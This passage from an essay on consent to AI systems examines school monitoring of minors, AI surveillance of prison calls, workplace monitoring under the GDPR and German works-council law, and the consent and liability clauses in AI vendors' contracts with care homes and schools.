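A fifteen-year-old therefore has very little formal say. American law often lets minors cancel their contracts, but she can't count on that if she clicks "accept" on a company's terms. In 2008 a federal court in Virginia held high-school students to the terms they had accepted to submit essays to a plagiarism checker their schools used. (The appeals court later decided the case on copyright grounds.) If she objects to her school's monitoring, she may need her parents' help to challenge it. One of the students in *Tell v. Lawrence Board of Education* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2025) is a minor who sues through her parents.

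This seems backwards for software that reads students' writing. Lawrence's student journalists probably understood Gaggle better than most parents did, and they spent months negotiating with administrators before the lawsuit. According to AASA, Congress was considering a bill in 2023 to extend COPPA to children up to 17, but that would help these students only if the law let them give or refuse consent themselves.

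Researchers generally need a child's assent as well as a parent's permission. Without waiting for Congress, a school could adopt the same rule for any AI system that its lessons don't require. If a sixteen-year-old refused to let an optional AI writing coach read her journal, the school would leave it off, even if her parents had said yes.

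## Can prisoners, or anyone else, consent to AI surveillance in prison?

Prisoners usually have to use the phone company their prison has hired, which records most of what they say, whereas a pupil who dislikes her school's monitoring can still message a friend from her own phone at home. Securus Technologies and ViaPath control more than 80% of the US prison phone market, according to Wong in *Private Equity Backed Prison Technology Is Monetizing Children's Data*.

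In 2023 Securus began using its archive of calls to build AI models that look for signs of crime. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025 that Securus had trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. Securus had also spent about a year piloting a broader model at places it refused to name, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*.

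The software can scan calls, texts and emails in real time. It alerts human agents to anything suspicious, and they decide whether to act. Kevin Elder, the president of Securus, said it can detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". According to Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes*, Securus says it has helped stop human trafficking, smuggling and gang activity but gave no specific examples of what AI contributed. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the model works.

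LEO Technologies, another Texas company, has marketed a tool called Verus since 2017. It transcribes calls and flags keywords that might interest staff. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* reports that Florida signed a deal with LEO in 2023. The company has also lobbied in Ohio, where lawmakers set aside $1 million in 2025 for software to transcribe and analyse every prisoner's phone calls.

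In July 2026 LEO launched a product that recognises speakers by voice, so that prisons can catch people who make calls using someone else's identification number. LEO promised in its press release that qualified staff would review every finding. But on its product page it offered to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified", as Stan (2026) points out in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*.

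### Callers pay to be monitored

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, limits what companies can charge for prison calls. When it set new caps in 2024, it fully counted only two of seven kinds of security cost. In October 2025 it voted two to one to count all seven, which added the costs of call monitoring and voice biometrics (FCC, 2025). Companies had to comply by April 2026.

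The FCC raised the cap on prison phone rates from 6 to 11 cents a minute (Bertram, 2025, *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps*). A 15-minute call can now cost up to $1.65 instead of 90 cents. Monitoring explains only part of the increase, because the FCC also adjusted for inflation and let companies add up to 2 cents a minute for the prison's own costs. Prisons can charge less than the cap.

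These companies reported $569.9 million in security costs, or 34.4% of all their reported costs, according to the FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025). The FCC found that companies had sorted these costs so inconsistently that it couldn't separate the costs of providing phone service from the costs of helping the police. It decided to count all of them until it had better data, partly because companies told it that some jails were giving up security tools or ending phone service. Bertram replies that the FCC could name only one sheriff who had ended phone service because of the 2024 rules.

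This probably helps pay for AI too. In June 2025, when the FCC delayed the earlier caps, its chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote that the FCC's actions could lead to wider use of safety tools that include "advanced AI and machine learning". The new caps may not last. A federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 decision in October 2026, and a challenge to the 2025 caps is still before it, according to UCC Media Justice, a campaign group involved in both cases.

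### A warning and a key press

Suppose a man in a Texas prison phones his sister. The call starts roughly like this:

1. He enters his identification number and dials.
2. A recorded voice tells them both that the prison records and may monitor the call.
3. His sister presses a key to accept the call, or just stays on the line.
4. The phone company treats this as consent from both of them.

The law often infers consent from what people do, and American courts have generally done so for prison calls. Under the Federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent is usually enough, so the brother's can make the recording lawful even if his sister objects. In effect he becomes her proxy, although she never appointed him and he is in no position to refuse.

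A key press can count as consent to location tracking as well as recording. In 2018 the ACLU's *Company That Handles Prison Phone Calls Is Surveilling People* described how Securus tracked the location of people who answered prisoners' calls on mobile phones. A recorded message told them that Securus would collect their location, then asked them to press 1 to accept the call. Securus paid for the service by adding 4% to prisoners' phone bills, even for calls where nobody used the tracking.

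In *Prisoners Alarmed to Discover That a Startup Is Training an AI*, Wilkins reports that Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, calls the recorded warning "coercive consent" because "there's literally no other way you can communicate with your family". That isn't true of every prison, since some families can still visit, but Wong notes that prisons are increasingly ending in-person visits, and the companies also scan electronic messages.

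By Miller and Wertheimer's test, pressure makes consent invalid if the offer unfairly takes options away. A prison that records calls to stop prisoners from threatening witnesses arguably takes away nothing they were entitled to keep. But a company that lets a prisoner speak to his sister only if it can train its software on their conversation is adding a condition that the call doesn't need. The pressure on him is the same in both cases, but only the second condition seems unfair. Whether his consent is valid therefore depends on whether there is a good reason for the condition. If there is a good enough security reason, the prison probably didn't need his consent.

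Even if the consent were voluntary, it wouldn't cover much. Of the four permissions an institution may want, the usual warning covers data collection, or at least recording. It only partly covers being subjected to the system, because "monitored" suggests a guard listening in, and few callers would guess that software might assess their emotional tone, as ViaPath claims its product can. It doesn't cover giving up legal remedies.

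The warning also doesn't cover reuse, because it doesn't mention training AI. Securus started building its models in 2023, so most of the seven years of Texas calls probably predate the project. A woman who stayed on the line in 2019 can't have agreed to a use that nobody had proposed to her.

A voiceprint also goes well beyond an ordinary recording, because it is a digital profile that identifies a person by voice. John Dukes, a former prisoner at Sing Sing in New York, recalled that Securus was testing voice recognition on him as early as 2019. He described his voice as "another part of myself that I had to give away again".

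### The people who pick up

The sister in the example hasn't been convicted of anything, but the software treats her much like her brother. Documented's *ICE May Still Have Massive Access to Rikers Island Data* (2025) reports that New York City's jail on Rikers Island uses a Securus platform that can make voiceprints of detainees and the people they call.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans a similar system that would combine voice recognition with video analysis and detention records, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers in AI surveillance*. ICE would build voiceprints from calls already in its archives, including the voices of people outside detention, and has not yet decided how long to keep the voiceprints, according to Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*. People who answered those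 calls years ago can no longer refuse by hanging up.

Children are on these calls too. The man might ask to speak to his eight-year-old daughter, who lives with his sister. Wong argues that COPPA, the children's privacy law, applies to prison phone companies and expressly rejects continued use of a service as a form of consent. Securus replies that its products "are not directed to children". But its own commercials have shown a child talking to a parent in prison, and Wong points out that it also markets tablets for detained young people. COPPA has an exception for law enforcement, but Wong reads it as covering only a child's name and contact details.

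If Wong is right, it's still unclear who should consent for the girl. Her aunt can't do so just by handing her the phone. Her father is her parent, but he is a poor judge of whether to let the company have her voice, because he can't talk to her if he refuses. If her mother is free to decide, the company should ask her. If she refuses, the company should still let the girl speak to her father, without analysing or keeping the girl's voice.

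Prisoners' conversations with their lawyers are meant to be confidential. New York City's jails don't record calls to numbers on a do-not-record list, which has more than 300,000 entries, according to a statement by Securus Technologies. The list protects lawyers without relying on anyone's consent, but only if their numbers are on it. In several states, people have sued Securus for recording calls between prisoners and their lawyers. The company has settled some of the cases and denies recording such calls on purpose.

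The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, argues that automated monitoring makes such mistakes more damaging. S.T.O.P. (2026) found that most lawyers' conversations escaped attention when prisons monitored fewer calls, but that mass surveillance now routinely captures them. A lawyer can't avoid this by refusing recorded calls, because she has an ethical duty to take her client's calls.

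### Can a prison do without consent?

Many prison officials would say that consent is irrelevant, because a prison doesn't need a man's permission to search his cell or to listen for threats to a witness. In New Orleans, Sheriff Michelle Woodfork signed a contract in August 2026 for AI that monitors prisoners' calls. She hopes it will expose criminal networks and deputies who smuggle contraband into the jail, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026). Prisoners would also be safer if she succeeded.

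This is mostly right. American courts have been sympathetic to it since *Turner v. Safley* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed prisons to limit prisoners' constitutional rights if the rules doing so are reasonably related to a legitimate aim such as security. Wong says courts often accept that pervasive surveillance is necessary for safety. Prisons would do better to rely openly on their security powers than to claim that callers have consented, because relying on those powers would require them to explain what the monitoring is for.

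But a rule can be reasonably related to security without being necessary for it. A better test would be whether the prison needs a particular tool to deal with a particular danger, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to everyone on the call. Listening to the calls of a prisoner whom staff suspect of threatening a witness would pass easily. Transcribing and analysing every call is harder to justify, because most of the people it affects are not under suspicion.

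Errors make consent harder still. S.T.O.P. reports that automated tools can misidentify speakers and misunderstand what they say, especially when the speakers are Black or Latino men. Keyword searches also ignore context, so an innocent remark can look like evidence of a crime. S.T.O.P. campaigns against this kind of surveillance and wants New York to stop recording every jail call and to require warrants again. In April 2026, the NYC Department of Correction's *Person-in-Custody Communication System* (2026) proposed keeping Securus under a new five-year contract worth up to $23.2 million.

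A fair argument for using AI to monitor calls is that it could spare families some intrusion. If the software reliably picked out the few dangerous calls, guards wouldn't have to listen at random to conversations about illness, money or a marriage. But for families to benefit, the prison would need to know how many dangerous calls the software misses and how many harmless ones it flags, and it would have to stop the random listening.

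A prison also needs a separate justification for each new use of surveillance. During the pandemic, at least three states used Verus to search calls for mentions of coronavirus, to try to track outbreaks. That may have been a good idea, but the power to monitor calls for escape plans doesn't automatically allow officials to monitor them for health information.

### Does security cover training a product?

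The Texas model is probably the strongest case for training AI on prisoners' calls. If Securus trains it on calls from Texas prisons and those prisons use it, they are learning from their own records to improve security, much as staff might study past escapes. The prisons would still have to show that they need the model and that training it requires so many private conversations.

It's much harder to justify using the calls in a product for other customers. A Texas prison has security powers to keep that prison and the people around it safe, and improving a product for a jail in another state doesn't do that. Securus could reply that every prison benefits if companies build better tools from shared data. That's a reason for a legislature to consider openly allowing companies to use the calls this way, with limits on what they keep and perhaps payment to the callers. As Tylek points out,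 Securus now charges prisoners while it collects their data.

Researchers collecting the same calls for a study funded by the federal health department would need approval from a review board that included a prisoner or a prisoner representative. They would normally also need consent from the people on both ends of the line. Securus is building a commercial product, so these rules presumably don't apply, and it doesn't even have to consult a prisoner council. Yet the product seems to need such checks more than a study does, because a prison can use it to decide whom to investigate.

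### A chatbot and a risk score

Prisoners may well want some uses of AI. In February 2026 ViaPath launched a free chatbot that gives careers advice to people preparing for release and reportedly keeps no memory of its sessions. BriefGlance's *AI for a Second Chance* (2026) reports 1,000 sessions a day among 640 people at one correctional centre in Laurel County. The article draws on a company announcement, and people in jail have little else to do, but the figures suggest some real interest.

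A prisoner can give valid consent to a chatbot like this because he can ignore it and still phone his family. The prison would have to keep its other careers help for people who prefer it, and parole boards shouldn't treat refusing the chatbot as a lack of effort. ViaPath should also ask separately before it reuses what prisoners type, since someone who asks for help with a job application hasn't agreed to let his messages train a crime detector.

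Risk scoring doesn't involve consent. In 2025 Britain's Ministry of Justice announced an "AI violence predictor" that would use information such as a prisoner's age and past involvement in violent incidents. Asking permission would defeat the purpose, because the most dangerous prisoners could refuse. But there are good reasons to be wary of such scores. The Marshall Project notes that the news organisation ProPublica found older American risk tools to be racially biased and "remarkably unreliable in forecasting violent crime".

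The ministry should therefore publish evidence of how often its predictor is wrong, and for which prisoners, before prisons act on it. If a prison moves a man to a stricter wing because of his score, he should be able to see the score, correct a false record of a fight and have someone reconsider the move.

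## Can employees consent, or must a union or works council agree for them?

Employees, unlike prisoners, can leave, but they depend on their wages, so their consent is rarely valid under European data-protection law. In Germany and Austria, an employer often needs both a good reason and a works council's agreement. American law has no equivalent council, and most American employees have nobody who can refuse for them.

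Suppose the manager of a German warehouse wants software that uses the pickers' hand scanners to time every item, score each picker's speed and flag long pauses. The manager hands out a consent form, and all 200 pickers sign it.

### Why 200 signatures may count for nothing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives an organisation six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is one of them, but only if the person gives it freely. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, concluded in a June 2017 opinion that employees "are seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", because they depend on the employer. If an employee might realistically suffer for refusing, her consent is invalid, even if no manager has threatened her.

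The pickers' forms probably fail this test, since the manager who collects them also decides who gets the good shifts. A picker who leaves tracking on by default hasn't consented either, because consent requires an active choice.

The Working Party left room for exceptions where employees can refuse without any adverse consequence. An optional AI tool that helps pickers practise German might qualify if their managers never learned who had used it. But an employer that needs everyone's data to run a system can't offer that choice.

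### What the employer relies on instead

An employer can use some data because the employment contract requires it, as with bank details for paying wages, or because the law does, as with tax. Neither ground obviously covers software that scores warehouse pickers on speed, so the warehouse would probably rely on its "legitimate interest" in running efficiently. According to the Working Party, the software would then have to be necessary and proportionate, and the warehouse would have to choose the least intrusive method. It might have to time a sample of shifts instead of every item, and it couldn't track anyone in the break room. The pickers could also object on compelling grounds.

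An employer has to be open with employees about why it uses their data. Baker McKenzie's *HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter* reports a ruling by Germany's Federal Administrative Court that an organisation can rely on legitimate interests only if it has properly told people what those interests are.

In theory, this probably protects a picker better than a consent form would, because the warehouse has to justify the software and can't avoid that by collecting signatures from people who are afraid to refuse. But the warehouse is the first to judge whether its justification is good enough, and it doesn't have to ask the picker anything. That resembles a care home giving itself permission for a camera, though the warehouse at least doesn't claim that the picker agreed, and a regulator or court can overrule it.

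*Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025) drew on reports from experts in ten EU countries and found few cases in which anyone had used the GDPR to protect workers' data. Most involved older technology such as video cameras and company email. Cases about algorithmic management (software that does part of a manager's job) were very rare outside platform companies, although a 2024 survey found that it influenced the work of 42.3% of EU workers. In another survey that Gaudio and Nogarede cite, 69% of employers said their algorithmic systems didn't process workers' personal data, which is hard to believe. Regulators do sometimes act. Spain's data protection regulator fined a company €200,000 for making its drivers use their own phones to run work apps that collected more data than the job needed.

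Gaudio and Nogarede conclude that individual rights can't adequately protect workers, because one employee has so little power against an employer. Article 88 of the GDPR partly allows for this by letting EU countries set more specific rules for employees' data, by law or through collective agreements.

### When a German works council has to agree

German employees can elect a works council. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination on certain subjects, so the employer can't act on them alone. Section 87(1) no. 6, in the translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, covers technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees".

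The word "designed" is misleading, because Germany's Federal Labour Court applies the section to any device that is objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024). Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, lists cases in which courts applied it to an Outlook calendar, an Excel spreadsheet and a company's Twitter account. In *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, the law firm CMS gives the example of meeting minutes written by Microsoft's Copilot, which let anyone who reads them see who said what. Even Südwesttextil, an employers' association for the textile industry, accepts in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that AI systems regularly need the council's agreement.

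The broad test makes sense for AI, even if negotiating over a spreadsheet seems excessive. A warehouse could buy scanner software to find lost stock and, a year later, use it to rank the pickers without installing anything new. If the test depended on the employer's intentions, the council would have no say until the employer announced the change.

The council's power varies with what the system does.

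| AI system | What the council can demand | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that scores pickers' speed | Agreement before use | It monitors performance |
| Meeting minutes written by Copilot | Agreement before use | They show who said what |
| A tool that filters staff for redundancy | Agreement on the selection guidelines | Section 95 covers guidelines for dismissals and transfers |
| Software that plans shelf layouts and records nothing about staff | Information and consultation | It changes how people work but can't monitor them |

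For the speed scores, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The warehouse tells the council about the software early enough for its objections to affect the plan.
2. The council brings in an expert at the warehouse's expense. Councils normally have to show that they need one, but the act treats an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI.
3. The two sides negotiate a works agreement. It might set out which data the scanners record, who sees the scores and whether a low score can count towards dismissal.
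4. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and an impartial chair. Its decision replaces the agreement.

If the warehouse starts using the software before this process ends, the council can ask a labour court to stop the use. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview, adds that a court may decide that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on the software.

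The fourth step means the council has no permanent veto. It can delay the software and win conditions on its use, but the committee can approve the software over its objection. In that case nobody the pickers elected has agreed to it, so "arbitration" would be a more accurate term than "consent by proxy". Arbitration still protects the pickers better than a manager's decision would, because the chair is impartial and the warehouse has to defend its plan.

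Employers complain mainly about delay. According to Covington, Germany's governing coalition wants to make it faster and easier to introduce AI at work while respecting co-determination. It expects employers' associations and unions to develop proposals. As of July 2026, the existing co-determination rights still applied.

### ChatGPT in Hamburg

A 2024 case in Hamburg tested how much an employer can do with AI before it needs the works council's agreement. The employer published guidelines on using ChatGPT and similar tools for work. Employees used ChatGPT in a web browser, through private accounts they paid for themselves. The group works council, which represents staff across a group of companies, asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an interim injunction ordering the employer to block ChatGPT.

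The court refused on 16 January 2024. Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, set out its reasons:

- The guidelines only governed how employees did their work. Co-determination covers rules about conduct in the workplace, which German law treats separately.
- The employer couldn't monitor anyone through ChatGPT, because it had no access to the private accounts. Browser records might reveal who used it, but an existing works agreement already covered browsers.
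- The council hadn't shown a concrete risk to health.

The employer still had to inform and consult the council about AI, but the court held that a failure to do so wouldn't justify an injunction.

The ruling is narrow. Freshfields, like Schulke and Papke, points out that the council would probably have to agree if the employer provided company accounts and could see who used them. Covington still tells employers to expect co-determination over clear rules on how staff use AI.

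The court's reasoning about monitoring is sound, since an employer can't monitor what it can't see. But private accounts leave consent to each employee instead of the council. She accepts the AI company's terms alone and pays for a tool she uses at work. How much this matters depends on whether she could decline. Schulke and Papke describe using ChatGPT as optional, whereas Freshfields writes that the employer directed employees to use it. If a manager expects everyone to use it, an employee who clicks "accept" consents no more freely than one who signs the warehouse's form.

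### Necessary but not sufficient

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *MK v K GmbH* (2024) that a works agreement doesn't make a use of data lawful if that use isn't strictly necessary. Until recently, many German employers had assumed that the works council's agreement was a sufficient legal ground.

In 2017 the group that owned K GmbH, a German company, introduced the personnel software Workday. K GmbH copied employees' data from its old system to a server belonging to its parent company in the United States. The works council had agreed to a test on two main conditions. The company could transfer only listed items, such as names, start dates and work contact details, and it couldn't use Workday to appraise anyone during the test.

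MK, an employee, alleged that the company had also sent his private contact details, pay, tax number, nationality and marital status. He argued that invented data would have been good enough for a test. He chaired the works council but sued as an individual, seeking €3,000 in compensation, according to CMS's *European Court of Justice*.

In December 2024 the court held that a works agreement has to meet the GDPR's general requirements, including that any use of personal data be necessary. It accepted that employers and works councils usually know best what a workplace needs, but held that they can't weaken employees' protection for economic or practical reasons. National courts must be able to review the whole agreement and disregard any term that doesn't meet those requirements. The case returned to Germany's Federal Labour Court, which awarded MK €200 in May 2025 because the company had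 sent more data than the agreement allowed.

The ruling limits what the pickers' council can trade away. Suppose it accepts constant timing in return for a longer lunch break, and most pickers are happy with the deal. A picker who isn't could still go to court, and if timing a sample of shifts would work just as well, the court would have to disregard that part of the deal. The council might also agree to let the vendor train its software on the pickers' data, but the warehouse would struggle to show that this was necessary, because it can run its shifts without it.

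The ruling makes negotiated solutions less certain. An employer that has spent months reaching an agreement can still lose in court to a single employee. But MK's case is a good reason to accept that uncertainty, because if the works council's agreement had been final, he would have had no way to question whether the test needed real data at all.

In an Austrian decision, by contrast, the works council hadn't agreed. CMS's *If a required works agreement is missing* (2026) describes an employer that used a tool called MyHR for 360-degree feedback, in which colleagues at different levels assess someone's work. The tool collected information about supervisors and showed it to managers. The employer had a general works agreement on employee data, but it didn't cover this tool. An employee complained to the Austrian Data Protection Authority.

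The authority held that an employer breaches the GDPR simply by using personal data without a works agreement that Austrian labour law requires. The employer couldn't rely on its legitimate interests. The authority banned the tool until the employer and the works council reached a valid agreement.

The reasoning would also apply to an AI tool that needed such an agreement. It gives employees a free way to enforce their council's rights, by complaining to the authority. But this was a first-instance decision that became final without review by a higher court, and it doesn't bind authorities in Germany. CMS doubts that the reasoning will survive and hopes the EU's Court of Justice will settle the question.

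If both decisions stand, an employer whose system requires a works agreement needs the council's consent and a justification that would satisfy a court. This makes a works council an unusual proxy, because it can't authorize unnecessary monitoring of the pickers, however many of them want it. By contrast, the mother in the camera example could choose monitoring she didn't need, and a daughter following her wishes might choose it for her.

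### What the AI Act adds

One rule in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, requires an employer to tell people about a system. Another bans a kind of system whether or not anyone agrees to it.

Software that scores pickers would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because that category includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Article 26 requires an employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. This rule doesn't apply yet. The EU amended the act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, and the rules for this kind of high-risk system now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

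Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives workers only notice. But the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still lets EU countries keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, and encourage collective agreements that do so.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says the ban exists because the science behind these systems is weak and workers have too little power to resist them. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job interviews and virtual workplaces.

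The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has narrow exceptions for medical and safety uses but none for consent. A warehouse couldn't use AI cameras to judge which pickers were angry, even if every picker and the works council agreed. It could use a system that detects when a forklift driver is falling asleep, because the act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion.

Where employees can't safely refuse, a ban protects them better than requiring consent, because a manager gains nothing by pressing them to agree. But it also overrides people who sincerely want such a system. A workforce worried about burnout couldn't choose to have cameras look for signs of it, since the guidelines exclude stress and burnout monitoring from the medical exception. That restriction seems reasonable while the systems are unreliable, but it would be harder to defend if they worked well.

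The ban doesn't cover software that infers emotions from written text, and it's unclear whether it covers a meeting transcriber that detects emotions as a secondary feature. Data-protection law may fill some of these gaps. Baker McKenzie reports that Italy's data-protection authority issued a warning about an AI plugin that analysed the sentiment of employees' messages at work.

### American employers rarely have to ask

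If the same warehouse were in the United States, the manager probably wouldn't use a consent form. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't prohibit, and can usually make monitoring a condition of the job. The risk of dismissal would make it doubtful that the pickers had freely agreed, but the employer seldom needs their agreement.

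Where American employees have chosen a union, federal law requires a private employer to bargain with it over pay, hours and working conditions. In a 1997 case about Colgate-Palmolive, the National Labor Relations Board held that this duty covers hidden cameras in the workplace, and a union could make a similar argument about software that scores pickers. However, if good-faith bargaining reaches a deadlock, the employer can generally impose its final offer, whereas a German employer would have to persuade the conciliation committee. An American union's power depends more on whether its members could strike, or on what it has already won in its contract.

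Fewer than one in ten private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so state law matters more for most people. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire anyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). It would also have banned using such systems to punish workers for unionising or to infer their religion, and required employers to give employees and job applicants written notice.

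Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He shared the concern behind it but objected to its "overly broad restrictions", according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. He also thought it overlapped with new rules from California's privacy agency. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records the veto as sustained on 2 March 2026.

The privacy agency's rules therefore matter more. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, they began to take effect in January 2026 and cover notice, access and opt-outs for employees when employers automate certain decisions. A right to opt out could give a Californian picker a say that SB 7 wouldn't have given her, but only if she can use it without damaging her position at work.

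SB 7 would have been useful, though less radical than its name suggests. An employer still would not have needed consent from either the employee or a union. After reviewing a picker's low score, a human manager could usually still have dismissed her, because she worked at will.

### Workplaces with no union or council

Many European employees have no representatives. A German works council exists only if employees elect one, and some can't. Benecke (2026) quotes a Federal Labour Court decision of January 2026, under which people who work mainly through an app can elect a separate council for their area only if the area counts as an establishment or an independent part of one. A city's couriers may therefore have no council of their own if the delivery company manages them through software and has no local managers.

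If the German warehouse had no council, it could introduce the scanner software without negotiating with anyone. It would still have to show that the software was necessary, and under the Works Constitution Act it would have to tell each picker how the plan affected her job. She could comment on the plan or make a complaint, and the warehouse couldn't penalise her for complaining. It would also have to consult employees directly about anything that might affect their health and safety, which might well include software that pushes them to work faster.

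From December 2027 the AI Act will also require the warehouse to inform the pickers. Recital 92 of the act says workers need this information even where other rules on informing and consulting them don't apply.

Under Austrian law, if a business has no works council, the employer needs each employee's consent to monitoring that affects human dignity. This lets employees say no, but it relies on individual consent where employees are weakest, because they have no council to support them if they refuse.

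Britain may require employers to engage directly with workers before using workplace monitoring technology. The government asked about such a duty in a 2026 consultation. The duty would help most if it applied before the employer signed a contract with the vendor, while workers' objections could still change the purchase.

Gaudio and Nogarede propose wider use of Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets non-profit organisations bring complaints on people's behalf. EU countries may also allow these organisations to complain without being asked, but no country in the study had fully implemented the article. Gaudio and Nogarede want all of it to be mandatory. A qualifying organisation could then bring a complaint about the warehouse's software even if no picker dared to put her name to one.

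## What does an institution agree to on others' behalf when it buys an AI system?

A German works council can make an employer negotiate before introducing new software. Residents, patients, pupils and prisoners rarely have a body with that power, so the institution settles most of how an AI system will affect them when it signs the vendor's contract. If anyone asks for their consent, it is usually after the contract is signed, and the consent covers much less.

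### One scribe, from need to renewal

Suppose the care home in the camera example belongs to a chain whose nurses spend hours typing notes. The company that supplies the chain's record-keeping software offers an AI scribe as an extra. The purchase is invented, but its terms come from PointClickCare's *Addendum to MSA* (2026), which covers a scribe sold to care homes.

| Stage | What it settles for residents | Who settles it |
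|---|---|---|
| Need | That the problem is slow typing and not too few nurses | The chain's managers |
| Choice | Which companies receive their conversations | The managers, who may only consider their existing supplier |
| Contract | What the vendor may do with recordings, and who pays for mistakes | Mostly the vendor's lawyers |
| Settings | How long transcripts last | The chain, within the software's options |
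| First use | Whether to record a particular conversation | The resident or her proxy |
| Update | New functions and new terms | The vendor |
| Exit | What the vendor keeps | Mostly the vendor's lawyers, when they wrote the contract |

The contract matters most, and a manager can accept it for every home in the chain by clicking a box. It lets PointClickCare and Nabla, whose software runs the scribe, use audio and transcripts to "tune, enhance and improve" the scribe and related products. If the chain later cancels, they may keep de-identified data for the same purpose.

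American health-privacy law may limit the use of patient data to train AI. The law firm Foley & Lardner's guide, *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care*, warns that training on identifiable patient information generally requires the patient's authorisation, unless the training counts as part of the provider's own operations. A vendor that improves its product for other customers may struggle to show that this exception applies.

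The chain chooses how long the scribe keeps transcripts. Keeping them longer helps if a family later disputes a note, but it gives residents less privacy. Residents might well disagree with the chain's choice, but the terms don't require anyone to ask them.

The chain also agrees not to share the results of any performance testing with third parties. If it measured how often the scribe misheard residents with slurred speech, it apparently couldn't tell a resident's daughter, although she would need the figure to make a sensible decision.

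A nurse asks the resident only after the institution has bought the system. A script for clinicians from the University of Calgary ends, "Do I have your permission to use the AI scribe for this visit?" It is a good script, which warns of errors and assures the patient that refusing won't affect her care. But a resident who would accept the recording if the vendor couldn't train on it can only accept or refuse the whole arrangement.

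The arrangement may also change after she agrees. PointClickCare can amend its terms for legal, technical or operational reasons if it gives the chain 60 days' notice, and the chain accepts the new terms if it keeps using the scribe.

Under SchoolAI's *Terms of Service*, a subscription to its classroom AI product renews automatically for another year unless one side gives notice at least 30 days before it ends. A school that misses that deadline commits both itself and its pupils to another year of the product.

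### The consent warranty

Vendors protect themselves with a consent warranty, a clause in which the institution promises that it has, or will get, the consent of the people affected. PointClickCare makes the care home "solely responsible" for that consent. A school that uses SchoolAI promises that it has any necessary consents "from or on behalf of students", and must cover the company's losses if someone sues because a consent was missing.

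General-purpose AI companies use broader wording. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, the customer promises that it has "all rights and permissions required" for whatever it submits. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) let a teacher accept the terms for the whole school if the teacher promises that the school has authorised them to do so.

The four vendors differ much more on training than on consent.

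| Vendor | Who answers for consent or permissions | What the vendor may use to improve its products |
|---|---|---|
| PointClickCare | The care home | Recordings, transcripts and logs |
| SchoolAI | The school | Aggregated, de-identified data |
| Anthropic | The school or teacher | Nothing that customers submit or receive |
| OpenAI | The teacher, and the school for student data | Nothing that teachers submit or receive |

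Consent warranties make sense because the home's nurses see the resident every day and can ask her, whereas the vendor may not know her name. But a warranty only determines which company bears the loss if nobody asked. If the home's promise is false, the home may owe the vendor money, but the resident still hasn't agreed to anything. In the IXL case, the Ninth Circuit held that a school's promise to a vendor couldn't make the school the parents' agent.

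In some warranties, the institution goes further and promises that it can give the consent itself. MagicSchool's *Notice of Magic School’s Practices Relating to Children’s Online Privacy* lets a school consent to the collection of children's data "by entering into an agreement to use the Service", so the school consents for its pupils when it agrees to use the product. In one version of MagicSchool's terms, an educator who uses it with children under 13 promises to have the authority to give that consent, and to have sent parents any notices the law requires. A parent who wants her child's data deleted must ask the school, because MagicSchool won't delete it without the school's authorisation. The company does rule out using children's personal information to train AI for general or commercial purposes.

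A fairer warranty would bind both sides. The home would promise to ask each resident, and the vendor would promise to tell the home accurately, in words a resident can follow, what happens to the recordings, and to let staff turn off training for anyone who refuses it.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the scribe leaves a resident's penicillin allergy out of a note. Under the scribe's terms, responsibility would pass down like this:

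1. Nabla caps its total liability at three months' fees.
2. PointClickCare supplies the scribe "as is" and accepts no responsibility for errors.
3. The chain agrees that finding and correcting errors is its own job and its staff's. It also agrees to cover PointClickCare's losses from claims over injuries or deaths, including those that follow from an error its staff missed.
4. The chain tells its nurses to check every note.
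5. A nurse at the end of a long shift approves the note without noticing.

The nurse is a sensible person to check the note, since she heard the conversation. But the chain bought the scribe to save her time, and it saves less time the more carefully she checks.

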